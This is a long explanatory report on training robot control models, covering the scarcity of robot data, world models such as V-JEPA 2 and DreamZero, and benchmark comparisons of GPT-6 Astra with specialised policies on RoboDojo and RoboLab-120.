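If robots need robot data, developers have very little to train them on. Potter says the largest AI models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, and cites an estimate that a developer could obtain about 300 trillion tokens of good text in total. There is no public collection of robot recordings of comparable size.

| Training data | Approximate amount |
| --- | --- |
| RT-2, robot data | 130,000 demonstrations |
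| π0, robot data | 10,000 hours, including 903 million time steps of the company's own |
| π0.5, robots doing chores in homes | 400 hours, plus data from other robots |
| GPT-3 (2020), text | 300 billion tokens |
| Largest AI models in 2026 | Tens of trillions of tokens |

Even 10 trillion tokens would be about 11,000 tokens for every time step that Physical Intelligence recorded for π0. The units are not really comparable, because a time step contains several images and up to 18 numbers describing movement, far more than a word, but is nearly identical to the step a fiftieth of a second earlier. The lack of variety may matter more than the amount. The company's recordings covered 68 tasks, though each was broad, while people have written about almost everything they do.

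The text used to train language models already existed, whereas every hour of robot data takes a robot and an hour of an operator's work. OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020, and its cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later gave the shortage of robot data as one reason, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). Still, 10,000 hours is only about five years of full-time work for one person, so at that scale a rich company can narrow the gap with money.

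AI companies seem to be buying data to train robots. Huxiu's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) cites a report by the bank Nomura that OpenAI has bought about 10 million hours of embodied data, a thousand times what π0 used. The figure is second-hand, and "embodied data" is a loose term that can include film of people at work as well as robot recordings. In the same article, the founder of a robot-data company says that it received more orders in two weeks than in the previous two months. Some came from developers of large general models that had previously only asked about prices. These developers evidently still see a use for physical data after Astra's success, which may even have encouraged them to buy it.

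General models might also make robot data easier to produce. In 硅谷101's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？*, a conversation with three researchers, Xu says that Astra can quickly rebuild a laboratory or office in simulation from a few pictures. This used to take a lot of filming and manual correction. A robot could then practise in the simulation, but it wouldn't learn much about contact unless the simulation reproduced friction and weight fairly well.

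### How far trained models generalize

*GR00T N1.6*, a report on a small test by the student robotics club ETHRC, suggests that a model trained on robots often works no more readily on a new robot than a chatbot does. The club tested GR00T N1.6, a VLA with 3 billion parameters from the chipmaker Nvidia, in simulation. The model failed in all 20 attempts to pick up a Coke can with a Google robot. A version fine-tuned (trained further) on real recordings from the same kind of robot succeeded in all 20.

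| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Nvidia's own result after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the can | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 97.5% |
| Move one object near another | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 75.5% |
| Close a drawer | 0 of 10 | 8 of 20 | 87.5% |
| Open a drawer | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 44% |

The perfect score did not mean that the fine-tuned model understood its instructions, which seem to have triggered a memorized movement without much influence on what the movement was. When told not to pick up the can, the model did so anyway in 70% of attempts, and ETHRC judged that the rest were failed grasps rather than obedience. When asked to move the gripper to each corner of the workspace, it reliably reached only the bottom right, the one position that had been in its training data. With no instruction, it never picked up the can.

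The contrast between 0 and 20 makes the original model seem to have learned less than it had. Robots differ in where they measure positions from and how far a command of a given size moves them, and a model that has never adapted to a robot's conventions can fail even if it has learned how to grasp. A person can explain those conventions to a general model in the prompt. The club's drawer results also look odd. If the true success rate for opening the drawer were 44%, ten failures in a row would happen only about 3 times in 1,000, so the club's set-up probably differed from Nvidia's in some way that mattered. The test does show that training on robot data doesn't by itself produce a model that works on any robot, and that a score on a trained task is weak evidence of how well a model will do on similar tasks.

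Newer VLAs may be less narrow. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that could follow new instructions and showed the "first signs" of combining skills from different tasks. The model folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry recordings. It also cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer, although Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that its training data contained only two episodes involving one. In the first, a robot pushed the fryer closed, and in the second, a different robot put a plastic bottle inside.

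The company considers π0.7's training more important than its network design, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. But the model is built on Gemma 3, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters, and the company added 860 million more for movement. The model could have learned what an air fryer is for from Google's text and pictures, and how to push and place objects from robot data. The sweet potato example therefore supports the case for robot data but doesn't show that robot data was enough.

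Physical Intelligence still expects its customers to train models for their own robots. In October 2026, less than six weeks after Astra's release, it opened a service that lets companies adapt its models to their machines (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Customers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it on the robot, and use its failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this cycle, a company called Almond had a robot that removes rough edges from parts used in its own assembly. Another company had an autonomous wheel loader filling a dump truck on a commercial site in Utah.

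The company chose these examples and gave no failure rates, but they involve real equipment and forceful contact, which most Astra demonstrations avoid. They also weaken the common objection that general models such as Astra depend on a data centre, because most of the customers ran this company's model in the cloud too, and some had trouble with their network connections.

### A planner above and a trained model below

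Many people in this camp would readily let a general model do the planning. In a two-layer system, one model interprets the scene, reasons about the task and picks the next step, and a VLA or another trained policy carries it out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) works this way, as do its successor Gemini Robotics 2 and Figure's Helix. SayCan used a similar split in 2022, but its planner chose from a fixed list of skills, whereas a VLA can accept instructions in ordinary language.

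π0.5 does both jobs with a single network. Given "clean the kitchen", it first writes a short subtask such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movement for it:

P(subtask and movement | observation, task) = P(subtask | observation, task) × P(movement | observation, subtask)

P stands for probability, and the bar means "given". The last term doesn't include the original task, so the movement depends only on what the robot observes and on the subtask. Anything in the request that the subtask leaves out can't affect the arm. If someone asks for a mug of coffee "without spilling" and the subtask is just "pick up the mug", the robot can still see that the mug is full, but it no longer has the instruction not to spill. The same problem arises when separate models do the planning and the moving, because the planner's instructions have to include everything important.

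Better planning does help. When Black and colleagues tested π0 on clearing tables, setting tables and bagging groceries, it did best when a human expert told it what to do at each step. An automatic planner also helped, but less. A stronger general model might narrow the gap between the automatic planner and the human expert.

However, a planner can't make up for an unreliable lower layer. Han Zheng, who runs a Chinese robotics company, told a conference in Shanghai in September 2026 that trained skills need both breadth and a high success rate, or good plans will fail when the robot tries to carry them out. If a task takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the robot finishes without an error in about 60% of attempts. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, that rises to about 90%. A planner that notices failures can retry some steps, but it can't easily undo some failures, such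 as breaking a glass.

### Replies to Astra

At the conference, held about a week after Astra's release, Han and several other founders and researchers discussed whether specialised robotics companies still had a purpose. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports their answers. Xu, who founded a robotics company, said that earlier vision-language models could bring a gripper near an object but then made useless movements. Astra could pick up a chopstick lying on a table, turn it and hand it over. It could not use chopsticks to move something else, stack boxes or fold clothes, and Xu called such complex physical interaction the last stronghold of robotics companies.

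His examples agree with Robocurve's trials, in which Astra handled a block easily but rarely fitted a puzzle piece into its slot. They also show how quickly a difficult task can become easy, since picking up something as thin as a chopstick would have been difficult until recently. Zhu Zheng, a cofounder of a company that builds models of the physical world, thought specialised companies had only one or two years to meet expectations.

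Wang Qian, chief executive of the robotics company X Square Robot, argued that if OpenAI or Anthropic entered robotics, they would also have to collect physical data, build simulations and deal with hardware, and would then be robotics companies like any other. This is a good answer to the claim that robots need no special training, but a robotics startup would still face a much richer competitor doing the same work. Everyone on these panels had a business or research programme to defend, although they went against that interest in admitting that the window was short.

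Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, argues that robotics companies working on factory floors gather physical data specific to each site, which general datasets can't reproduce (reported in O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). Such data may be hard to buy. Recordings from one packing line might show how a particular carton buckles or where a worn conveyor tends to jam. None of this is on the web, and a company without robots on that line has no way to record it.

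That gives an advantage to whoever has access to the site, but they don't have to use the data to train a VLA. Liu and colleagues found that Astra does much better on a real arm with even one recorded demonstration in its prompt. A factory could put its own recordings in the prompt instead of training a model, if a few examples were enough for the reliability it needed. Shen Yujun, the chief scientist of a robotics company in the Ant group, expects robots at work in homes and factories to keep producing recordings, which may become training material for the next generation of general models.

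## The view that robots need a learned model of the physical world

A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns which movement a human operator would make next, but it doesn't have to learn how that movement will affect the objects around the robot. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, two of the best-known researchers in AI, think robots need to predict such effects. They propose a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the current state and an action.

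### Why language may not be enough

LeCun left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris to build world models. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end. In talks, LeCun often compares them with a child, who by the age of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as all the text used to train a very large language model. Bytes are a crude measure, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Still, a child learns to pick up a cup without having read anything, so text can't be the only way to learn that skill.

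Li, who founded the San Francisco startup World Labs, wrote in an essay that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn the statistical structure of space and time, including "how objects respond to force" (quoted in O'Brien, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). In an interview transcribed in 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), she said that intelligence began before language, about 500 million years ago, when trilobites first sensed light and started to tell predators from prey.

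The evolutionary argument, based on trilobites, is the weaker part of the case. Sight evolved long before speech, but a machine need not acquire its abilities in that order. The argument that text leaves out physical detail is harder to answer. People rarely write down what everyone can see, such as how far a bottle slides when someone pushes it near the base, and no one can tell from a general description how far a particular bottle will slide on a particular table.

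Li returned to the subject at the robotics conference CoRL in November 2026, two months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. According to 雷峰网's *李飞飞最新 CoRL2026 演讲实录*, she said that robotics had changed a lot recently but the basic problem had not. Whatever the method, a robot has to understand the state of the world, predict the results of its actions and plan with them. Developers also need simulated environments, because they can never record enough real ones.

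### How a world model chooses a movement

Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, aₜ the action that the robot takes, and f the world model:

predicted next state = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Training adjusts f so that its predictions match what happened:

loss = average of |f(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁|

The bars mean the size of the difference, added up over all the numbers that describe the state. Unlike a network that copies an operator, a world model doesn't need records of someone doing a task well. It can learn as much from a glass that fell as from one that stayed upright.

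The world model by itself does not decide anything. A separate program, the planner, tries out many possible actions in the model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal g:

chosen actions = the a₁, …, a_T that minimize |predicted state after T steps − g|

Suppose a robot has to move a full bottle 10 cm to the right without knocking it over. The state consists of the distance the bottle has moved, in centimetres, and the angle it leans, in degrees. The goal is (10, 0), and the planner gives an error of one degree the same weight as an error of one centimetre.

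| Candidate action | Predicted state | Distance from the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push 10 cm near the top | (4, 90) | 6 + 90 = 96 |
| Push 10 cm near the base | (9, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Push 6 cm near the base | (5, 0) | 5 + 0 = 5 |

The planner chooses the long push near the base. The hand travels just as far in the push near the top, so geometry alone would not distinguish the two. The prediction that the bottle will fall rules out the high push.

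After the push, the camera might show that the bottle moved only 8.5 cm. The planner then starts again from there, with 1.5 cm to go. Replanning after every action keeps small errors from accumulating. Looking further ahead takes much more computation, because with three candidates at each step, there are 9 possible sequences of two actions and 59,049 of ten. Later predictions are also less reliable, because each one builds on the errors in earlier ones.

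### V-JEPA 2: planning from video

LeCun's approach had its most thorough robot test while he was still at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on a small amount of robot data (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

For the video training, they hid parts of each clip and had the network predict what was missing. The network did not have to reproduce the missing pixels. An encoder E turns the clip into a compact description made of numbers, and a predictor P has to fill in the description of the hidden parts:

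loss = |P(E(visible parts)) − Ē(whole clip)|, counted over the hidden parts

The model predicts descriptions because much of a video is unpredictable and irrelevant. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every leaf on a tree, while a description can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a moving ball. But if the encoder gave every clip the same description, the predictions would always be right and the model would be useless. To guard against this, Assran and colleagues took the correct answers from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the original, and did not let training adjust Ē directly.

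At this stage, the model had learned how scenes tend to change, but not how a robot's actions change them. The researchers froze the encoder, which had about a billion parameters, and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm. The recordings came from Droid, a public collection. They included failures and had no labels for the task or outcome. Each four-second clip became 16 frames, and each action was the usual seven numbers for the change between two frames. The predictor learned to compute the description of the next frame from the frames and actions so far. Training also penalized errors in predictions two steps ahead, which the model built on its own first prediction.

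To give the robot a task, someone supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for the action a with the lowest cost:

cost of a = |P(a, present frame, hand position) − E(goal picture)|

The planner draws 800 random movements, has the model predict the result of each, and keeps the best ones. It then draws 800 more near those, and after ten rounds the arm carries out the average of the final distribution. Planning one movement of at most about 13 cm this way required 8,000 predictions and took 16 seconds on a single graphics card.

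Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, an early VLA that they had further trained on all of Droid. Each figure below is the average of the results from the two laboratories, with ten attempts in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
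| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These results were good for a model trained on so little robot data, with none from either laboratory. The arm placed the box in 65% of attempts but grasped it in only 25%, which is odd because it has to grasp the box before placing it. With 20 attempts per task, some of this may be chance, and the starting positions of the objects and the arm varied between trials.

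The robot also had help that the success rates don't reflect. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner worked towards the first picture for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, so a person had in effect done the high-level planning. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked, because the model had to infer from the picture alone which way "forward" was. Each step took 16 seconds to compute, so one attempt needed almost five minutes of computing.

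In one of the laboratories, the same kind of planner also ran with an earlier version of Cosmos, a video generator made by Nvidia. Cosmos predicts images rather than compact descriptions, and each movement took four minutes even with a tenth as many candidate actions. The arm reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never picked up and placed an object. This supports LeCun's argument for leaving out details such as leaves, at least when the planner has to test thousands of actions.

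### Predicting video and movement together

Researchers at Nvidia found another way around the cost of searching. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe DreamZero, which generates a short video of the task going well together with the movements that would produce it. They call this a world action model. It splits the problem into two probabilities:

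P(video, movements | past, instruction) = P(video | past, instruction) × P(movements | past, video)

The left factor is ordinary video prediction. The right factor is inverse dynamics, which means working out a movement from pictures taken before and after it. One network learns both at once using π0's flow-matching method, except that it recovers both video frames and commands from noise, rather than commands alone.

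The hope is that the left factor, which predicts video, already contains most of the knowledge a robot needs. DreamZero started from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters that had learned from web video how cloth folds and doors swing. It then had to learn what its own robot looks like in such scenes and which commands go with which pictures. Ye and colleagues argue that VLAs lack this advantage because they start from models trained on still pictures and text. That might help explain why RT-2 learned no new movements from web data.

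To train DreamZero, researchers collected about 500 hours of recordings with a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and offices, favouring variety over repetition. They tested it in new surroundings with new objects. On ten kinds of task that were in the training data, its average progress was 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the better of two VLAs that had first been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. On ten kinds of task that were not in the training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, its average progress was 39.5%, compared with 16.3%.

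On a single Franka arm, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks, a measure that gives credit for partly finished tasks. It fully completed 22.5% of attempts, compared with 12.5% for the best VLA.

To separate the effect of the method from that of the robot data, Ye and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same recordings and tested them on easy picking and placing. DreamZero averaged 50% progress and a VLA with 14 billion parameters averaged zero. However, they had built that VLA from the first half of a larger vision-language model's layers, which may have damaged it. Size also mattered for DreamZero, whose version with 5 billion parameters reached only 21%.

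DreamZero's failures usually came from errors in the video it generated. The arm accurately carried out the motion in the video, even when the video showed the hand closing on empty air. A better video generator should therefore make a better robot policy, which would be another form of transfer, from video rather than text.

Speed was a serious obstacle. A straightforward version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds to generate a 1.6-second chunk of movement. The researchers reduced this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven updates a second, by using faster chips, fewer steps for removing noise and other changes. After each chunk, real camera images replace the generated ones in the model's memory, so errors in the video do not build up. But the model needs two of Nvidia's data-centre processors, its memory covers only about six seconds, and it has trouble with tasks that require accuracy to within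 a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

DreamZero also differs somewhat from the kind of world model LeCun proposes. O'Brien reports that LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". DreamZero predicts a future that fits the instruction, together with the action. It doesn't compare the outcomes of different actions, such as pushing a bottle near the top or near the base. Its results are therefore good evidence that learning from video helps robots, but weaker evidence that robots need to search through possible futures.

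Several companies have since released similar systems. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on its newest world models, describes a single network for text, images, video, sound and movement. The network can predict the video that would result from pictures and a series of movements, infer the movements in a video, or generate both video and movements from an instruction. It represents movement as the shift of a hand, head or vehicle between frames, so it can be trained on film of people with tracked wrists as well as robot recordings. When Nvidia wrote the report, the smaller version, after further training on Droid, ranked first among robot policies on RoboArena, a public comparison on real robots.

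In October, *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reported a 78.8% success rate on four real-robot tasks, compared with 65.0% for π0.5. The model gets its vision and language abilities from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, so it builds on a language model more than it replaces one. In November, the video company Runway released Praxis-1, which has 27 billion parameters and also predicts video and actions together. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), anyone may download and adapt it, and its launch partners include makers of a humanoid, an industrial arm and a warehouse packing station.

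But world action models do not always beat VLAs. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 tasks, *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports scores of 36.8% for the Cosmos 3 policy and 28.0% for π0.5, but only 25.7% for DreamZero. DreamZero's large lead in Nvidia's own trials evidently depended on the tasks, the robot or the training data.

### Generated worlds for training and testing

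A world model that doesn't control a robot can still help train one. If it can generate a realistic kitchen that responds to a robot's movements, developers could train a control policy there without risking damage to real objects. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a written description and updates it as a user moves around. Nvidia already uses Cosmos 3 to make artificial training videos, but describes complete training environments as a longer-term aim.

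Li's company, World Labs, works mainly on this side of the problem. Its newest model, Atlas, generates scenes that stay consistent in three dimensions from one viewpoint to the next. *Atlas* (World Labs, 2026) presents the model as a way to turn films of real places into simulations for robots. At CoRL, Li showed scenes that Atlas had generated from different numbers of photographs of the main square at Stanford. With two photographs, it generated a square that resembled Stanford's but was mostly invented. With eight, it got nearly everything right except the church, which none of the photographs showed. With 33, it reconstructed the whole square.

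Invention of this kind does little harm when a robot needs many different kitchens to practise in, but it is a problem when the robot has to know what is behind a particular cupboard door. A generated scene can also look right but behave wrongly. In July 2026, World Labs bought SceniX, a startup that builds robot simulations. 钛媒体's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局* attributes the purchase to the view that video models alone are not physically or spatially consistent enough to give robots useful feedback.

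Studies that use world models to test robot policies allow a check on this. Researchers give the model the first camera image of a real attempt and the robot's movements. The model generates a video of the rest of the attempt, and a judge decides whether the task succeeded in the video. If the verdicts match the real outcomes, developers could eventually test new policies without a robot.

The results conflict. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies in 90 sessions each, with GPT-5 judging the videos. The policies' predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, where 1 is perfect. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) described a similar test with seven policies, 105 attempts and human judges. Cosmos-Predict2.5, a version of Cosmos, reproduced none of the real successes, and the study's proposed model reproduced a third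 of them. The published percentages imply that this was 3 of 9 successes in the 105 real attempts. Cosmos was right most of the time, but only because it mostly generated failures and most of the real attempts had failed.

Part of the disagreement may arise because a single outlier can produce a high correlation. *AnyRank* (2026) tested seven policies inside a world model called Ctrl-World. Overall, the results correlated strongly with real-world performance, but this depended on one policy that stood apart from the others. Among the remaining six, the world model gave little indication of which was better. Twenty real trials of each policy did not settle the order of those six either, so they probably performed similarly. For now, a world model may help identify a bad policy, but a company choosing between two good ones still has to test them on robots.

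### Whether general models already contain a world model

Predicting text well requires some knowledge of how the world works. To continue a story in which someone pushes a full bottle near its top, a language model has to predict a spill. General models may therefore have learned an implicit world model, which nobody designed and which exists only in the network's weights. If so, robots may not need a separate one. OpenAI, which has turned away from video models for robotics, is in effect betting that this objection is right.

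There is some evidence that language models can learn world models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network never received a picture of the board, but researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. Astra goes further by writing down symbolic models of unfamiliar games, though Marcus, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the key question is how robust this ability is. Isola, who thinks the limits of language models in robotics are fading, attributes the doubts about their spatial sense to Li and the doubts about their grasp of cause and effect to LeCun.

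Supporters of explicit world models can reply that implicit world models have a gap in their training because they learn by prediction, an objective that does not single out actions and their results (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, 2026). A general model may know that bottles topple when pushed near the top, yet have no good estimate of how hard a push a particular bottle can take. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* adds that language models predict the results of actions better when developers train them directly on records of actions and their results.

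This reply seems right, but it drops part of the original claim. If the same language model can learn from such records, the robot needs training on actions and their results, but not necessarily a separate network. Li herself said at CoRL that it was open to discussion whether a robot should represent the world implicitly or explicitly, as long as the robot understood the world. Cosmos 3 and World Dreamer v5-lite also combine language with physical prediction, so a strict choice between language models and world models looks increasingly artificial.

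The general model could also build the world model itself. In *D-World* (2026), language-model agents work with an explicit, editable simulation of the scene and correct it using measurements from the real robot during the task. If the simulation assumes the wrong friction for the bottle, a gentle push can reveal the error before a hard one knocks the bottle over. The simulation also provides a check on the language model, which is unreliable at judging its own plans. This approach might make up for much of what text leaves out, though a wet towel is harder to simulate than a bottle on a table.

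### How much robot data world models still need

World models reduce embodied training, sometimes greatly, but none of the systems above that control a robot avoids it.

| System | What it learned from before robot training | Robot data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video | Under 62 hours |
| DreamZero | Web video, through Wan2.1 | About 500 hours |
| π0 | Web pictures and text | About 10,000 hours |

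The table overstates the reduction in robot data because the systems attempted different tasks, and π0's laundry folding was harder than anything V-JEPA 2 did. Some robot data is also unavoidable, since video doesn't show which commands produce a robot's movements. A world action model may need only a little. DreamZero adapted to a new two-armed robot after 30 minutes of varied recordings, although the new robot's grippers were much like the old one's.

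After that, video of people can replace some robot recordings. DreamZero's average progress on nine unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with only 12 minutes of video of people doing them and no record of commands. The margins of error are wide enough that the gain could be partly luck. If the gain holds up with more data, developers could use the enormous supply of existing video, which would do more to close the data gap than hiring more operators.

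For demanding work, researchers still train on the task itself. *Agentic World Action Models* (2026) compared several systems on eight real-world tasks, training a separate copy of DreamZero on demonstrations of each one. Video also doesn't record force, although Ye and colleagues suggest that later models could predict touch and force as well as images. The data for this would have to come from robots or from people wearing sensors, since the web has almost none.

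## How general models score on manipulation tests

Before autumn 2026, general models rarely finished a manipulation task when they chose the arm's movements themselves. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's July tests, in which such models fully completed at most 5.5% of a set of simulated tasks. Since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, researchers have run thousands of further attempts with Astra and its rivals, in simulation and on real arms.

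Several of these tests also include specialised robot models, which are much harder to beat if they have trained on the tasks than if the tasks are new to them too.

### RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The simulated tasks use two robot arms mounted 60 cm apart at a table. Some tasks test generalization by changing the background and lighting and scattering up to 25 irrelevant objects. Others test memory. In one, an object disappears on a conveyor belt, and the robot later has to pick out a matching one. The remaining tasks test precision, long sequences of steps, and open-ended instructions in words or pictures. The test opened in July 2026 with 30 specialised policies, and by 10 September its public ranking listed 40.

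Zhang and colleagues had Astra attempt each simulated task 50 times, for 2,100 trials in total. Before each movement, Astra received pictures from three cameras and the positions of both arms. It then chose target positions for one or both grippers, and ordinary software worked out the joint angles. Astra had no depth measurements, and it kept all the earlier text but only the two latest sets of pictures. Each attempt ended after 100 commands or a fixed amount of movement. The time Astra spent reasoning did not count toward either limit.

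Astra came first, with the following success rates:

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 (best specialised policy) | G0.5 (next best) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

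The specialised policies had the advantage of training on the tasks. RoboDojo comes with training data, and the version of π0.5 released for it was trained further on its tasks, while Astra attempted them zero-shot. Astra had a smaller advantage, because it received a short written description of each task and of the stages that earn partial credit, which the specialised policies did not.

Astra's lead depends heavily on the open-ended tasks, which the specialised policies hardly ever completed. Averaged over the other four abilities, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. The overall ranking also hides enormous differences between individual tasks:

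| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits to make the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation with number blocks | 40% | 0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4% | 42% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Pick out a matching mahjong tile | 0% | 90% |

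Astra presumably knows the rules of tic-tac-toe, so misunderstanding the game is unlikely to explain its 50 failures. In one recorded mahjong attempt it picked the right tile, but it never completed the task. While building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks as it reached for the next one. These failures fit the old distinction between knowing what to do and doing it, but the T-shaped block is a counterexample, because pushing it into place takes a series of careful corrections.

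The result is also weak evidence about general models as a class. With the same software, GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash 1.9%, so the software alone doesn't explain Astra's score. Astra's first place was brief, and by 1 October Williams was describing it in the past tense.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving Astra a demonstration, which had helped a great deal in Liu and colleagues' trials on a real arm, but Astra did worse with one. Across 340 matched attempts, success fell from 22.9% without a demonstration to 17.9% with one given as pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with one described in text. The demonstrations came from different arrangements of the same objects, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied.

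Astra was better at coping with faults in its own equipment. On eight pick-up tasks it could otherwise solve, it still succeeded every time with the camera images upside down. It succeeded in four of eight when the forward, sideways and up axes were all reversed, and in three of eight when a random error averaging 10 cm shifted each movement. Eight attempts are very few, and persistence might explain some of the successes. Still, in one episode with reversed axes, Astra's output included a note that its estimate of forward and back had been reversed.

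In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the robotics company Galbot tested whether Astra and a trained policy work better together. The policy, π0.5, had already been trained on RoboDojo's tasks. It proposed each movement, and Astra could accept, shorten or replace it. On ten RoboDojo tasks with five attempts each, the pair succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts (48%) and Astra alone in 13 (26%). Published results for π0.5 alone average about 16% on the same mix of tasks. Over 85% of the pair's movement came from π0.5.

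The trained policy had a clearer lead when the robot had hands with fingers. Galbot's researchers trained one π0.5 model on 100 demonstrations for each of ten simulated tasks, then tested it on five new cases per task. It averaged 44 points out of 100 for progress, compared with 17 for Astra alone and 62 for the two together. On hanging up a mug, π0.5 scored 62, Astra 4 and the two together 82. Astra often closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away, or lifted it with a poor two-finger grip.

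### RoboLab-120

RoboLab-120 is almost the opposite of RoboDojo. It has 120 simulated tasks for a single Franka arm, most of which involve putting a named object in the right place. They test whether a robot can recognize objects, understand relations between them and carry out steps in order. RoboLab supplies no training data for its tasks. The specialised policies in Galbot's comparison had learned from Droid's recordings of the same kind of arm and attempted the tasks zero-shot.

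On ten of these tasks, with five attempts at each, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts. π0.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 policy each succeeded in 18, and DreamZero in 17. Adding π0.5's suggestions lowered Astra's score slightly, to 46. A trained policy seems to help when it was trained on the task, but otherwise Astra may waste decisions correcting the policy's suggestions.

Researchers at Nvidia tested Astra on the full set in a study called Astranomy. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that Astra scored 74.8% when it ran inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which kept its earlier context, and 66.3% when the researchers called the model directly for each movement. The best specialised policy on the ranking, Lakeside, scored 51%. According to *JustRUA* (2026), the study used Astra as a robot policy that issues action chunks, so no other trained model controlled the movements.

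Other teams have repeated the comparison. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra scored 57.1% with a standard budget and 69.2% with ten times that budget. Each specialised policy it lists had 1,200 attempts, ten for each task. An agent built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon later scored 85.6%, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

| System on RoboLab-120 | Type | Success |
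| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent built on Gemini 4 Argon | General | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | General | 74.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten times the standard budget | General | 69.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, called directly by Nvidia | General | 66.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard budget | General | 57.1% |
| Lakeside | Specialised | 51.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | Specialised, world action model | 42.9% |
| Cosmos 3 policy | Specialised, world action model | 36.8% |
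| π0.5 | Specialised, VLA | 28.0% |

One general model's scores vary by almost 18 points depending on the surrounding software and budget. Even its lowest score is higher than the best specialised policy's, so the general models' advantage on these tasks doesn't depend on one favourable set-up.

This is the strongest evidence so far that general ability can be worth more than robot training, but it applies to a fairly easy kind of movement. Galbot's researchers attribute the different rankings on RoboLab and RoboDojo to the tasks. RoboLab mostly involves understanding an instruction and placing objects with one gripper, while RoboDojo has more two-armed work, soft objects and difficult contact. The difference in how much the models practiced the tasks probably matters too. RoboDojo is closer to the situation of a company that wants one task done all day and can collect demonstrations of it,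 while RoboLab is closer to that of a household robot that receives a new request every few minutes.

Simulated scores may not carry over fully to real robots. Nvidia says that its RoboLab ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's ranking on real robots, but that finding predates Astra and covers the order of the policies, not their success rates. A general model could exploit something that simulators do unusually well, such as moving an arm to exactly the requested position.

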